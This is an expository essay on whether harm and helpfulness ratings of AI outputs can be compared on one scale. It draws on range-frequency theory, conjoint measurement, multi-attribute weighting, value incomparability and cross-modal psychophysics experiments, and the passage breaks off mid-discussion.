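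Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the formula on pay. They asked 325 people to imagine finding out what 22 equally good colleagues earned, and to rate from 1 to 7 how satisfied they would be with each salary. Two lists of salaries both ran from $40,000 to $52,000, so $46,000 was halfway between the lowest and highest salaries on each, but it ranked 9th from the bottom on one list and 14th on the other. With equal weights, the formula predicts ratings of about 3.6 and 4.4. After the researchers excluded 104 people with unusual answers, such as the same rating for every salary, the rest rated $46,000 significantly higher on the list where it ranked higher. The average salary was slightly higher on that list, so people who only compared each salary with the average should have been less satisfied with $46,000 there.

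Ratings also depend on more than rank. In a rival theory called decision by sampling, people only count how many items are better or worse, which would give the output in the batch example a 3.2 and a 0.8. That theory can't explain why moving the top or bottom salary changed people's ratings in Birnbaum and Rouvere's other experiments. Of the six theories they compared, only range-frequency theory accounted for all the results.

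People also bring their own comparison set to a rating task. Birnbaum and Rouvere cite a 1963 study in which children of about ten put middle age at 36, students put it at 41, and people in their seventies put it at 49. In their own data, people who earned more than $52,000 gave the same salaries lower ratings than people who earned less. Some people rated every salary 1 and commented that nobody could live on so little, while others rated every salary 7.

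Memories of this kind should make a rater steadier. Suppose she remembers 20 earlier outputs with harm between 0 and 10, ten milder than this one and ten worse, and pools them with the batch. The formula now gives the output 2.1 in the mild batch and 1.9 in the severe one. The verdict still changes, but only because the helpfulness rating is exactly between those two ratings. But different raters remember different things. A moderator who has spent a year reading threats would draw on very different examples from someone who has only asked a chatbot for recipes.

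Remembered sets also make the theory hard to refute outside a laboratory. Someone who has never rated an output might read advice to mix bleach with an acid cleaner and find it more harmful than helpful. She might be perceiving two intensities on one scale, or she might be comparing the advice with everything she has ever been told, which nobody can list. Birnbaum and Rouvere inferred their participants' remembered salaries from the ratings themselves, by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, and urged caution about predictions beyond the salaries they had used.

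### Can a developer fix the set?

One could reply that ratings change between batches only because nobody has controlled the batches. If all raters judged outputs against the same set of other outputs, the harm ratings should stabilize, and then perhaps a 3 for harm could be compared with a 3 for help.

Anchoring the scale is the easiest way to try this, but ratings can still depend on the other items in the set. In the batch example, both sets had the same lowest and highest values, yet the ratings differed by 1.2 points because the rank had changed. In the laboratory, Mellers and Birnbaum told some judges to call the lightest dot pattern 1 and the darkest 5 or 100, and the spacing of the other patterns still shifted the ratings. Describing each point in words doesn't hold the set constant either, and some descriptions are openly relative. For example, HelpSteer2's top score for verbosity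 is for outputs that are particularly long for that prompt.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, used a fully labelled scale and shared items. They had 160 undergraduates rate imaginary students' exam performance on nine points, from "Very Very Bad" to "Very Very Good". Some judges saw a class where most students had done badly, and others saw one where most had done well. Forty students appeared in both classes with the same marks, and they got higher ratings among the weak classmates, so the labels and shared students did not prevent the ratings from shifting with the class.

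The shared students did reveal the shift, and it was orderly. When Mellers and Birnbaum let the final step from impression to rating differ between classes, their estimated values for the exam marks were almost identical across classes. A developer could use shared outputs in the same way. If one group of raters gives an output 2.6 for harm and another gives it 1.4, the two numbers represent the same harm, and a few dozen such outputs would provide a conversion table. But the table would only convert one group's harm ratings into the other's. Helpfulness would need its own table, and neither table would show how harm ratings compare with helpfulness ratings.

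Anchoring vignettes have the same limit. Gary King and colleagues introduced them in 2004 for surveys that compare countries. Respondents rated how much say they had in their government, and they also rated a few fictional people, described identically to everyone. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people.

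With AI outputs, the vignettes could be three fixed outputs of increasing harm. A lenient rater might score them 0, 1 and 3 and give a new output a 2. A strict rater might score them 1, 2 and 4 and give the new output a 3. Both place the new output between the second and third vignettes, so they agree, provided that they understand the vignettes alike and each scores the vignettes and the new output by the same standards. Three other vignettes could reveal the same kind of agreement about helpfulness. Someone would still have to decide whether the middle vignette for harm is level with the middle vignette for helpfulness, because the raters' scores can't determine that.

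Constrained scaling tries to make raters use numbers in the same way by training them on a standard scale. For instance, a person judges a tone, then learns which number the scale assigns to it, and after many such corrections rates other things on the same scale. Boring (2004), in *Cognition and Psychological Scaling*, reports 15 short experiments with this method. Earlier work had shown that it greatly reduces variation in how people use a scale, both between people and within one person's judgments. Boring found that it produced less variation than magnitude estimation when people rated the brightness of colours. It was also more sensitive than magnitude estimation when people rated the visual appeal of web pages, which, like helpfulness, has no physical measure.

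Boring also found that people who had trained on one sense carried the scale over to another. This is the closest any of these methods comes to comparability. If someone learns that a certain tone is a 60 and then calls a light 60, she seems to be reporting that they are equally intense. But the range of the stimuli still influenced ratings across the senses, as you would expect if she had learned to say 60 for anything about three fifths of the way up the range she was shown.

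Training raters to judge harmfulness would also be a problem because the trainer needs correct answers. For tones, a formula turns sound pressure into a number, but someone at the company would have to declare that one output is a 3 for harm and another is a 3 for help. Raters could learn to apply those numbers very consistently, but the company, not the raters, would have made the comparison between harm and help.

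A developer might accept that and adopt a convention, ranking every output against one fixed collection of a thousand others and calling it "more harmful than helpful" if it ranks higher for harm than for help. The results would be stable, but they would depend on the collection. Suppose the collection comes from a well-behaved assistant, with 900 outputs that are completely harmless and most of them very useful. A decent guide to filing a tax return that contains one rude remark might rank above 950 of them for harm and above only 400 for help, and would count as more harmful than helpful. Against a collection full of scams and bomb recipes, the same guide would count as more helpful than harmful.

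## The view that attributes become comparable only through trade-offs

On this view, harm and help can be compared only by asking whether a gain in one is worth a loss in the other. For example, a developer may have two drafts of a guide to filing a tax return, one with a rude remark and one that is polite but leaves out a step. She needs to know whether removing the remark is worth losing the step. Developers usually face choices like this, and rarely need to know whether a single guide is more harmful than helpful.

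People who hold this view can accept whatever psychologists discover about perception, since equal intensity doesn't establish equal worth. The makers of a homework helper for ten-year-olds and of a tool for security researchers could agree about every intensity and every rank, and still want very different exchange rates between attributes. Each company can reveal its rates by choosing between outputs.

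Tenants who trade rent against commuting time only have to compare whole flats. Their choices could therefore create comparability between rent and commuting time rather than just reveal it, even if every choice must rest on some earlier comparison, as a critic might object.

### Two scales from one ranking

In 1940, a majority of a British scientific commission declared fundamental measurement impossible in psychology. Narens and Luce (1986) explain in *Measurement* that this was because physicists can give addition a physical meaning by putting two weights in the same pan of a balance, but nobody can do anything similar with two sensations. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that a scale doesn't need such an operation. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, starts from a ranking of combinations, such as an animal's preferences among different amounts of food after different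 delays. If the ranking meets certain conditions, it yields a scale for each attribute, and the two scales share a unit.

*The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* (Luce, 1996) describes how to find the unit by matching a step on one attribute to a step on the other. Suppose an output about a blocked drain gives little help and contains a careless remark about bleach, and a rater judges that adding instructions for a plunger would improve it exactly as much as deleting the remark. Suppose she also judges that, if the plunger instructions were added and the remark were still there, adding a section on cleaning the pipe under the sink would again be worth as much as deleting the remark. The plunger instructions and the pipe section are then equal steps in helpfulness, which the rater has established by judging only which changes are equally good, without giving any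 numbers.

The ranking has to meet two main conditions. One is independence, which means that a rater's order of preference on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. If she prefers the more helpful of two harmless outputs, she must also prefer the more helpful of two equally dangerous ones. This is a serious obstacle for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a clear recipe for nerve gas is worse than a muddled one. A developer can avoid the problem by defining helpfulness to exclude help with dangerous acts, as Askell and colleagues did, but then the two attributes are no longer separate.

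Double cancellation requires smaller trade-offs to add up to larger ones. In the table, a rater has ranked nine outputs from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The points, which she did not supply, are one set of values whose totals reproduce her ranking.

| | Low harmlessness (0 points) | Middle harmlessness (4 points) | High harmlessness (6 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low helpfulness (0 points) | Rank 1, total 0 | Rank 2, total 4 | Rank 4, total 6 |
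| Middle helpfulness (5 points) | Rank 3, total 5 | Rank 6, total 9 | Rank 7, total 11 |
| High helpfulness (8 points) | Rank 5, total 8 | Rank 8, total 12 | Rank 9, total 14 |

Independence holds, since the ranks rise along every row and down every column. Double cancellation also holds. The rater ranks middle helpfulness with low harmlessness (3) above low helpfulness with middle harmlessness (2), so going from low to middle is worth more to her in helpfulness than in harmlessness. She also ranks high helpfulness with middle harmlessness (8) above middle helpfulness with high harmlessness (7), so going from middle to high is worth more in helpfulness too. Going all the way from low to high should then be worth more in helpfulness, and it is, because she ranks high helpfulness with low harmlessness (5) above low helpfulness with high harmlessness (4).

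If she had swapped ranks 4 and 5, the ranks would still rise along every row and column, so independence would hold, but double cancellation would fail. She would value each one-level improvement more in helpfulness but the full two-level improvement more in harmlessness. The developer could not assign points to the three levels of each attribute so that their sums reproduced that ranking. She could have a good reason for the swap. She may think that thorough help makes dangerous content worse, in which case the value of help depends on the level of harm and a sum is the wrong formula.

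Ranking nine outputs doesn't determine the points exactly. Helpfulness values of 0, 8 and 13 with harmlessness values of 0, 6 and 10 fit the same ranking. With finer levels, fewer sets of values fit, and in the ideal case Narens and Luce describe, a researcher can only multiply both scales by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each. The scales then have unit comparability without level comparability, like the two hikers' altimeters. The shared unit measures worth to the person who did the ranking, so another rater may have a different one.

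The ideal case also assumes that some change in one attribute can offset any change in the other, although later versions of the theory relax this. The assumption is false for a rater who thinks no amount of plumbing advice could make up for poisonous gas, so that rater has no exchange rate between the two attributes.

### How important is safety?

Developers usually ask people how important each attribute is and use the answers as weights, because this is quicker than building scales from rankings of combinations. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on multi-attribute utility theory, explains that this method goes wrong because a weight depends on how much the options differ on the attribute. The question "how important is safety?" therefore cannot be answered until someone specifies which difference in safety is being considered.

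Suppose a developer makes two comparisons between versions of an assistant. Her exchange rate is the same in both. She would give up one percentage point in the share of users' problems solved to avoid two harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. The versions differ widely in safety in the first comparison and only a little in the second.

| | Wide range of safety | Narrow range of safety |
|---|---|---|
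| Problems solved, worst to best | 60% to 80% | 60% to 80% |
| Harmful outputs per 10,000, worst to best | 100 to 0 | 10 to 0 |
| Worth of the full gain in problems solved | 20 points | 20 points |
| Worth of the full gain in safety | 50 points | 5 points |
| Weight on safety | 50/70, or 71% | 5/25, or 20% |

If she gives safety a weight of 71% in every comparison, she will choose badly in the second one. Suppose one version solves 80% of problems with 10 harmful outputs, and another solves 60% with none. If each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best, the weighted total is 0.29 for the first version and 0.71 for the second. She would pick the second, giving up 20 percentage points of solved problems for a gain in safety that she values at 5 points.

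Swing weighting elicits weights in a way that makes the range explicit. The developer imagines a version that is worst on every attribute and chooses the attribute she would most like to swing from worst to best. In the wide comparison she chooses safety, whose swing gets 100 points. She then compares the swing in problems solved with the swing in safety and should give it 40 points, since 20 is 40% of 50. Dividing each score by the total of 140 gives weights of 71% for safety and 29% for problems solved. In the narrow comparison, problems solved would get 100 points and safety only 25.

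People do not reliably make this adjustment on their own. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber varied the ranges of attributes and found that people's direct judgments of importance changed too little. Gregory Fischer reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) that weights followed the range more closely when people judged swings or explicit trade-offs than when they rated importance. A developer who doubles harmlessness scores because someone said safety is "twice as important" as helpfulness is therefore probably treating a general attitude as an exchange rate.

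### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Raters who choose between outputs usually don't say how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need this information to make trade-offs. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better wording on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

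They turn the example into a proof in which two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which output is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their raters would record identical choices, so any training method that uses only those choices would give both developers the same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

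The proof is consistent with conjoint measurement, which also uses only an ordering. Its ordering covers whole combinations of attributes, so it includes choices that weigh a gain on one attribute against a loss on the other. Raters who only compare outputs to the same prompt weigh accuracy against style whenever one output is more accurate and the other is better written, but they never have to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

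Whitfill and Slocum chose money as their unit because they wanted one that means the same on every prompt. Raters named the most they would be happy to spend to get the better output instead of the worse one. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs from two public collections. The raters reported that naming a sum took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. Some raters used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. The researchers then trained models so that differences in reward would match the stated values.

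Some of the values are easy to understand. One rater gave 0.13 to a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". Another pair got 6.34, but its worse output was only "#NAME?", which looks more like a spreadsheet error than a chatbot's response.

In their most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated values picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, they picked the preferred model 92% and 33% of the time, respectively. This is decent evidence that what people say they would pay for separate improvements roughly adds up to what they want overall.

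The results from ordinary training are weaker. On pairs held back from training, the model trained on stated values favoured the better output 51.6% of the time and the model trained on choices 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting each pair by its stated value widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on stated values did slightly better on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and clearly worse on pairs that differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). One would expect this pattern if it had learned to give more weight to large improvements, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. They also report a 50% gain in average reward from a simulation in which another reward model supplied the exact size of every difference, without the noise that people would add.

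The raters didn't actually pay anything. On a small set of shared pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time. To put different people's sums on one scale, the researchers divided each person's values by their spread, which treats all raters as if they cared equally about output quality. Sums of money may also understate harm to others. A rater might pay very little to keep an output about poisonous gas from reaching a stranger, because the sum measures what the improvement is worth to her, not to the person who would breathe the gas.

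The method puts a price on the whole difference between two outputs, not on each attribute. But if raters would pay about $6 to remove a point of harm and $2 to add a point of help, a developer could infer that a point of harm is worth three points of help. That ratio still depends on the range of harm considered, because the first point on a form may represent a rude word and the last point may represent a death.

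### When no rule can combine the scores

Conjoint measurement and stated payments both start with a person's overall judgments. Developers often start instead with separate scores for each attribute and use a rule to combine them into an overall score. If the scores are only ordinal and cannot be compared across attributes, no sensible rule exists. Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem of this kind about voters in 1951, and *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) adapts it to adjectives whose application depends on several attributes.

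The proof is short for two attributes. Assume that the rule ranks outputs by their two scores alone, that an output with higher scores on both attributes always ranks higher, and that relabelling either attribute's scores without changing their order never changes the ranking. Output A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and output B scores 2 and 3.

Suppose the rule ranks A above B. A must still rank higher if relabelling shrinks its lead in helpfulness to almost nothing and stretches B's lead in harmlessness as far as we like. The more helpful output therefore wins every such conflict, and harmlessness can at most break ties in helpfulness. If the rule ranks B above A, harmlessness dominates in the same way. If A and B tie, every pair with this kind of conflict must tie. B would then tie with both A and an output C that scores 3 and 1, so A and C would have to tie, even though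 A scores higher than C on both attributes.

Interval scales don't help, because changing each attribute's unit and zero separately can enlarge one lead and shrink the other just as freely. Hedden and Nebel discuss a broader theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya for attributes on different types of scale, such as length in words (a ratio scale) and rated helpfulness (an ordinal one). If nobody can compare the two, any rule that meets similar conditions and doesn't reverse its rankings over arbitrarily small changes must ignore one attribute completely.

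A developer could escape the theorem by ranking one output above another only when it is at least as good on every attribute, but this leaves most interesting pairs unranked. She could instead give harmlessness absolute priority and use helpfulness only to break ties. The slightest drop in harmlessness would then outweigh any gain in helpfulness, and Hedden and Nebel consider such priorities extreme for many concepts. A shared scale of intensity would also escape the theorem, since it would make the attributes comparable. Hedden and Nebel find this unappealing as a general solution because it seems nonsensical to them to compare, for instance, how courageous a person is with how honest she is.

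They reject the condition about relabelling because, they argue, numbers alone can't distinguish a new label from a real change. Suppose two people measure the same boxes, and all of one person's figures are double the other's. She may be using half-inches where the other uses inches, or she may believe the boxes are twice as big. Similarly, the increase in B's harmlessness lead in the proof could reflect either new labels or A becoming far more dangerous. A good rule should give the same result under new labels but take the added danger into account.

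Hedden and Nebel therefore state rules in terms of the degrees themselves, so that a particular amount of harm offsets a particular amount of help. A price works the same way, since £2 a kilo is the same price as 0.2p a gram. Many such rules satisfy the other conditions, and Hedden and Nebel don't say which is correct.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Even a rater who compares whole outputs may find that some pairs have no order. Suppose a patient asks about a new drug. Output A lists every side effect frankly and may frighten some people into stopping their treatment. Output B is gentler and leaves out the rarest ones. A thoughtful rater may conclude that neither is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang used what she calls the small-improvement argument to argue against inferring from this that they are equally good.

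Fixing one clumsy sentence in A produces a slightly better version, A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. But fixing a sentence doesn't seem to settle whether frankness is better than gentleness. If A+ is not better than B, then A and B were not equally good, so A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

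Chang (1997) argues in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* that things that have value, such as A and B, are never incomparable, and that they can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equally good. She later called this relation being "on a par". It is a problem for conjoint measurement, which needs a ranking in which one of any two outputs is at least as good as the other. It is also a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which gives A and B equal scores if raters split evenly over them. Any real improvement to A should then make raters favor it, but it might not if the two are on a par.

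A sceptic can reply that the rater has failed to see which output is better. If B is better by a margin too fine for her to notice, fixing a sentence in A may not close the gap, and she will be just as unsure about the improved version, A+, as she was about A. The philosopher Andreou has examined a "huge-improvement" variant of the argument, which would be harder to dismiss this way, but she thinks there is probably a way around it too. She suggests that if incomparability exists, the interesting problem lies within an option, because at least one of the two resists being classed as good, bad or fairly neutral.

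Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, go further and deny that any such gaps exist. They argue that, for any comparative word, if two things can be assessed for the quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. Many philosophers disagree, usually because a word like "good" or "clever" covers several qualities. Hans Kamp, for example, described a person who is less quick-witted than another but much better at solving mathematical problems. He thought that without an agreed way to weigh the two abilities, neither person is cleverer.

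Part of the case for comparability rests on the seemingly obvious inference that if A is a good output and B is not, then A is better than B. Comparability explains why this inference works. B can't be at least as good as A, because then B would be good too. If the two are comparable, A must therefore be at least as good as B, which makes A better. Without comparability, A need not be at least as good as B, since possibly neither is at least as good as the other.

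The inference allows few gaps in the ordering. Suppose B has no order relative to any version of A in a series running from sloppy to superb. If B is good, every version of A must be good, because otherwise B would be better than the ones that weren't. If B is not good, no version of A can be, because a good one would be better than B. So the sloppy and superb versions must either both be good or both not be good, which is hard to believe if the series is long.

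Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to the arguments from this inference and maintains that incomparability is possible. A defender of incomparability could say, for instance, that the inference seems obvious because people usually picture things that differ in only one respect. Dorr and colleagues concede in a companion paper that opponents may take the controversial consequences of comparability as further reasons to reject it.

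Dorr and colleagues' principle concerns which of two outputs is better overall, and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to comparing harm with help directly. They also propose a version for sentences such as "this output is more harmful than it is helpful", but it applies only if the output's harm can be compared with the helpfulness of something, and its helpfulness with the harm of something. Jacob Nebel, who defends full comparability with Dorr, also wrote with Hedden that comparing courage with honesty seems nonsensical. The two positions are consistent, because a rater can hold that one of any two outputs is at least as good as the other and still see no sense in asking whether either is more harmful than helpful.

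The principle also doesn't tell a rater which of the two outputs about the drug to choose. If frankness and gentleness have a correct exchange rate that nobody knows, a rater who must choose can only guess, and the developer will record her guess as a preference.

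## Laboratory tests of a shared scale

Experiments can test whether people use one scale of intensity or only compare each item's standing among the others. Some researchers have asked people to double and triple intensities, to see whether the results fit the arithmetic of a single scale. Others have changed the set of items to see whether people's matches change.

### Doubling and tripling within one sense

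When Stevens asked people to make a sound twice as loud, he assumed that they could perceive ratios of loudness and that by "twice" they meant the number 2. Narens (2006) explains that he and Luce developed formal theories to make such assumptions explicit, and tested the most important ones with colleagues. Ellermeier and Kattner (2026), in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, describe how Narens's 1996 theory provides a separate test of each of Stevens's two assumptions. Both tests use magnitude production, in which a person adjusts a stimulus until it seems, for instance, three times as intense as a standard.

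The first test is for commutativity. A person hears a quiet noise and adjusts a second noise until it sounds twice as loud. On a later trial, she adjusts a third noise until it sounds three times as loud as the second. On other trials, she triples first and then doubles. Commutativity holds if both orders end at the same sound level.

Suppose a listener actually multiplies loudness by W(2) when told "twice" and by W(3) when told "three times". Whichever instruction comes first, the starting loudness is multiplied by both W(2) and W(3), so the final loudness is the same even if her factors are 1.8 and 2.5. She would fail the test if she treated one instruction as multiplying and the other as adding. From a loudness of 10, doubling and then adding 20 gives 40, whereas adding 20 and then doubling gives 60.

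The second test, for multiplicativity, is stricter. Doubling and then tripling must end where a single instruction to make the noise six times as loud would end:

$$W(2)\times W(3) = W(6)$$

If a participant's factors for "twice" and "three times" are 1.8 and 2.5, her factor for "six times" must be their product, 4.5. If it is 4, she fails the test, even if she is consistent in every other way.

In Narens's theory, commutativity and some technical conditions together imply that a person's perceived intensities form a ratio scale. If multiplicativity also holds, a researcher can take the person's numbers at face value. If a rater's judgments of harm satisfied commutativity but not multiplicativity, "twice as harmful" would always mean the same ratio to her, but nobody could tell from the word "twice" what that ratio was.

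Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) ran both tests on loudness in *Empirical evaluation of axioms fundamental to Stevens's ratio-scaling approach*. People's settings were consistent with commutativity but often violated multiplicativity. Ellermeier and Kattner report the same pattern in later work on brightness, the size of circles, the duration of tones and the intervals between pitches.

People might also pass the first test and fail the second because they add instead of multiplying. Someone who adds two units for "twice", three for "three times" and six for "six times" gets the same result from "twice" and "three times" in either order, but that result is five units, not six. Ellermeier and colleagues answer this concern with an earlier experiment of their own, in which six people followed one instruction to multiply a tone's loudness and another to add a fixed interval of loudness. The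 order of the two instructions made a significant difference in only 6 of 24 conditions. Narens showed that if the order of ratio and difference instructions doesn't matter, people carry out both on the same internal ratio scale. This fits Torgerson's view of ratios and differences.

### Going through a second sense

In 2010, Luce, Steingrimsson and Narens extended the test to two dimensions. The person makes a light twice as bright as a noise is loud, then a noise three times as loud as that light is bright. If she maps both senses onto one scale and measures intensity from the same reference points throughout, the order of the two instructions shouldn't matter.

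In the 2010 experiments, people judged only loudness, though the tones differed in pitch. All four people who did the crucial task passed, and four more passed in a follow-up with coloured squares. But in both studies, the same doublings and triplings ended at a different intensity when they went through a second pitch or colour than when they stayed within one.

Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum ran the first test across two senses in 2021. Twenty people saw a grey square on a monitor and heard a half-second burst of noise at the same time. They clicked buttons to follow instructions such as "make the sound three times as loud as the light is bright", and the reverse. The researchers dropped a twenty-first person, who admitted that she had sometimes judged how dark the square was. Each person made 168 settings, including 14 runs of every route. The researchers tested each person separately, once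 for routes that began and ended with a light and once for routes that began and ended with a sound, for 40 tests in all. They set a lenient significance threshold, at which about 4 tests would fail by chance.

Commutativity failed in 7 of the 40 tests, and only one person failed in both directions. Multiplicativity failed in 17. For that test, people first matched one sense to the other and then made the result six times as intense, because a single step would have left them in the wrong sense. They usually reached a higher intensity with "six times" than with doubling and tripling. Earlier experiments within one sense had found the opposite. Ellermeier and colleagues concluded that people do use one ratio scale for loudness and brightness, but that researchers shouldn't read the numbers literally.

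Ellermeier and Kattner repeated the experiment with 13 people, including Ellermeier. This time the same people also doubled and tripled within a single sense, and everyone completed each route 15 times.

| Experiment | Tests of commutativity | Failures | Failures expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across senses, 2021 | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Across senses, 2026 | 26 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Within one sense, 2026 | 26 | 2 | 2.6 |

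People failed tests within a single sense about as often as expected by chance, but the same people failed about a third of the tests across senses.

A test that finds no significant difference may have too little data, so the researchers also computed Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 for commutativity means that the observed settings are three times as probable if commutativity holds as they are if it fails. Across senses, 6 of the 26 factors were above 3.2 in favour of commutativity, 3 were equally strong evidence against it, and 17 were inconclusive. Within a sense, 10 favoured commutativity and 2 were against it. With only 15 runs, the experiment could hardly have produced stronger support. One person's two routes ended at nearly identical average luminances, 35.54 and 35.48, but the Bayes factor was only 3.81.

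Ellermeier and Kattner write in their abstract that commutativity held for most participants both within and across senses, but in their discussion they call the evidence across senses "somewhat inconclusive". The individual results support the discussion, since commutativity across senses failed in at least one direction for 8 of the 13 participants.

The averages also show a pattern that the separate tests miss. When a route ended on a sound, all 13 people set it louder on average if they had doubled first and tripled second than if they had done the reverse. The gap across the group was 2.6 decibels, compared with about half a decibel when people stayed within hearing. If order made no difference, all 13 would lean the same way in about one in 4,000 experiments. When a route ended on a light, seven people set it brighter on average with one order and six with the other.

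Other replications are no more decisive. Kohler and Heller, in *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production*, found inconclusive Bayesian evidence, and Ellermeier and Kattner report that Kohler's data showed failures in 31% of tests. *On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness* describes a larger replication of the 2021 experiment with more statistical power. It found stronger evidence for commutativity in some people and against it in others, but the group result remained inconclusive. Because the failures persisted with more data, it seems more likely that some people do depart from commutativity than that the failures were due to chance.

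### Moving reference points

People may have a shared scale and still fail such a test. Jürgen Heller, a psychologist at the University of Tübingen, explains failures with global psychophysics, the theory that Naumann tested, in which a person's reference can depend on whether a stimulus is the standard or the one being adjusted. A person who goes from light to sound and back adjusts the sound on the first step and uses it as the standard on the second, so her reference for loudness may change between the steps.

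A simplified version shows what this does. Let B and L be the brightness and loudness on one shared scale, with each counted from its own reference. When the person adjusts the sound, she sets it so that

$$L - l_{\text{adj}} = W(p)\,(B - b_{\text{std}})$$

Here b_std is her reference for a light that serves as the standard, and l_adj is her reference for a sound that she adjusts. When she then adjusts the light, she uses two other references, b_adj and l_std. Working through both orders for a route that begins and ends with a light, the final brightness after doubling and then tripling exceeds the final brightness after tripling and then doubling by

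$$\bigl(W(3) - W(2)\bigr)\,(l_{\text{adj}} - l_{\text{std}})$$

The two orders therefore agree only if her reference for loudness is the same in both roles. Her references for brightness do not affect whether they agree. For a route that begins and ends with a sound, her references for brightness have to be the same instead.

Suppose the light starts at a brightness of 10, W(2) is 2 and W(3) is 3. Let l_adj be 1 and the other three references 0. Doubling and then tripling gives a loudness of 21 and then a brightness of 63. Tripling and then doubling gives a loudness of 31 and then a brightness of 62. Commutativity therefore fails by 1, even though the example assumes a shared scale.

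Heller (2023), in *A common representation of perceived intensity and the near-miss to cross-modal commutativity*, applied his theory to the 2021 data and found that the references depended heavily on role. Ellermeier and Kattner report that his full analysis found this in all but one of the 20 people, with higher references for whatever the person was adjusting. When references differ in this way, the theory predicts small, systematic failures in which doubling first gives a higher final setting. Most of the failures in 2021 were in that direction, as were the sound settings of all 13 people in 2026. The light settings in 2026 were not. If the theory is right, those 13 people moved their reference for brightness but not, on the whole, their reference for loudness.

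References might also explain why routes that cross between senses end at different levels from routes that stay within one sense. In 2026, people who doubled and then tripled a sound ended 3.6 decibels higher if the intermediate step was a sound than if it was a light. When they tripled and then doubled it, the difference was 5.7 decibels. The difference between routes was significant in 18 of 26 tests that ended on a sound and 10 of 26 that ended on a light. In the simplified version, doubling and then tripling a brightness of 10 gives 60 if the reference is 0. If the reference is 2 whenever a second sense is involved, the light starts 8 above the reference and ends 48 above it, at 50.

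This defence relies on references that nobody can observe, and Heller estimated them from the same data they are supposed to explain. Under this defence, people share a scale whether they pass or fail the test, and the result shows only whether their references stayed steady or moved. The experiment was meant to test for a shared scale, but it now assumes one and measures the references instead. Ellermeier and Kattner concede that the account is still post hoc and that context effects might explain the results instead. They suggest trying to move the references on purpose, for example by changing the background light or noise.

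Another approach is to keep people from knowing which stimulus is being adjusted to match the other. *Cross-modal matching and internal references* proposes showing a light and a sound together and asking only which is more intense, while a computer uses the answers to choose the next pair. In ordinary matching, people shorten the range of whichever stimulus they adjust. If they do so because of the stimulus's role, the shortening should disappear when they don't know the roles. Naumann and Oelert tried this with six people in *Beyond the Regression Effect*. They report that the shortening was absent, as the theory predicts, but that results varied from person to person. Six people are too few to settle whether the roles cause the shortening.

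### What a perfect pass would leave open

Even if everyone had passed, the experiments would not show that a light can be as intense as a sound. Suppose someone has two unconnected scales and starts the session by arbitrarily pairing a dim square with a soft noise. When asked to make a sound twice as loud as a light is bright, she judges the light to be five times as bright as the dim square, so she sets the sound ten times as loud as the soft noise. When the task is reversed, she uses the same pair in reverse, and the arbitrary choice cancels out. She would pass just as easily if she had paired the dim square with a deafening noise.

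These imaginary people match ratios instead of levels, as relation theory holds. When Ellermeier and colleagues say that commutativity implies a common ratio scale, they rely on a theorem that one scale can represent both kinds of judgment. A researcher can always choose the units of loudness and brightness so that the dim square and the soft noise have equal values on that scale, even if people pair them only out of habit.

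A person who judges each stimulus by its standing among the others could also pass the test, as long as those standings don't change. In these experiments they mostly stayed the same, because the researchers mixed all types of trial in every block. Each person therefore judged much the same set of lights and sounds throughout. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to change the other stimuli people encounter.

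### Changing the set

Researchers began to dispute whether the set of stimuli matters soon after the experiments with smells and greys. According to Heller's *Cross-Modal Correspondence*, von Hornbostel took the consistency of his matches as a sign that they are absolute. In 1934 Cohen disputed that consistency on empirical grounds and proposed that a match depends on each stimulus's position relative to others in the same sense.

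Mellers and Birnbaum ran the most direct test in 1982. Their stimuli were small squares filled with black dots. Six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, appeared in every set. In one set most of the other patterns were light, and in another most were dark.

Their first experiment showed how easily the set of patterns changes ordinary scores. In it, 883 students judged the darkness of single dot patterns, either on a rating scale or by magnitude estimation. The scores for 12 and 18 dots were further apart than the scores for 60 and 90 when most patterns were light, and closer together when most were dark. People whose instructions included examples as high as 900 gave much higher numbers than people whose examples stopped at 300. One group's average estimate for 27 dots exceeded another group's average for 40, although every group agreed that 40 dots looked darker than 27.

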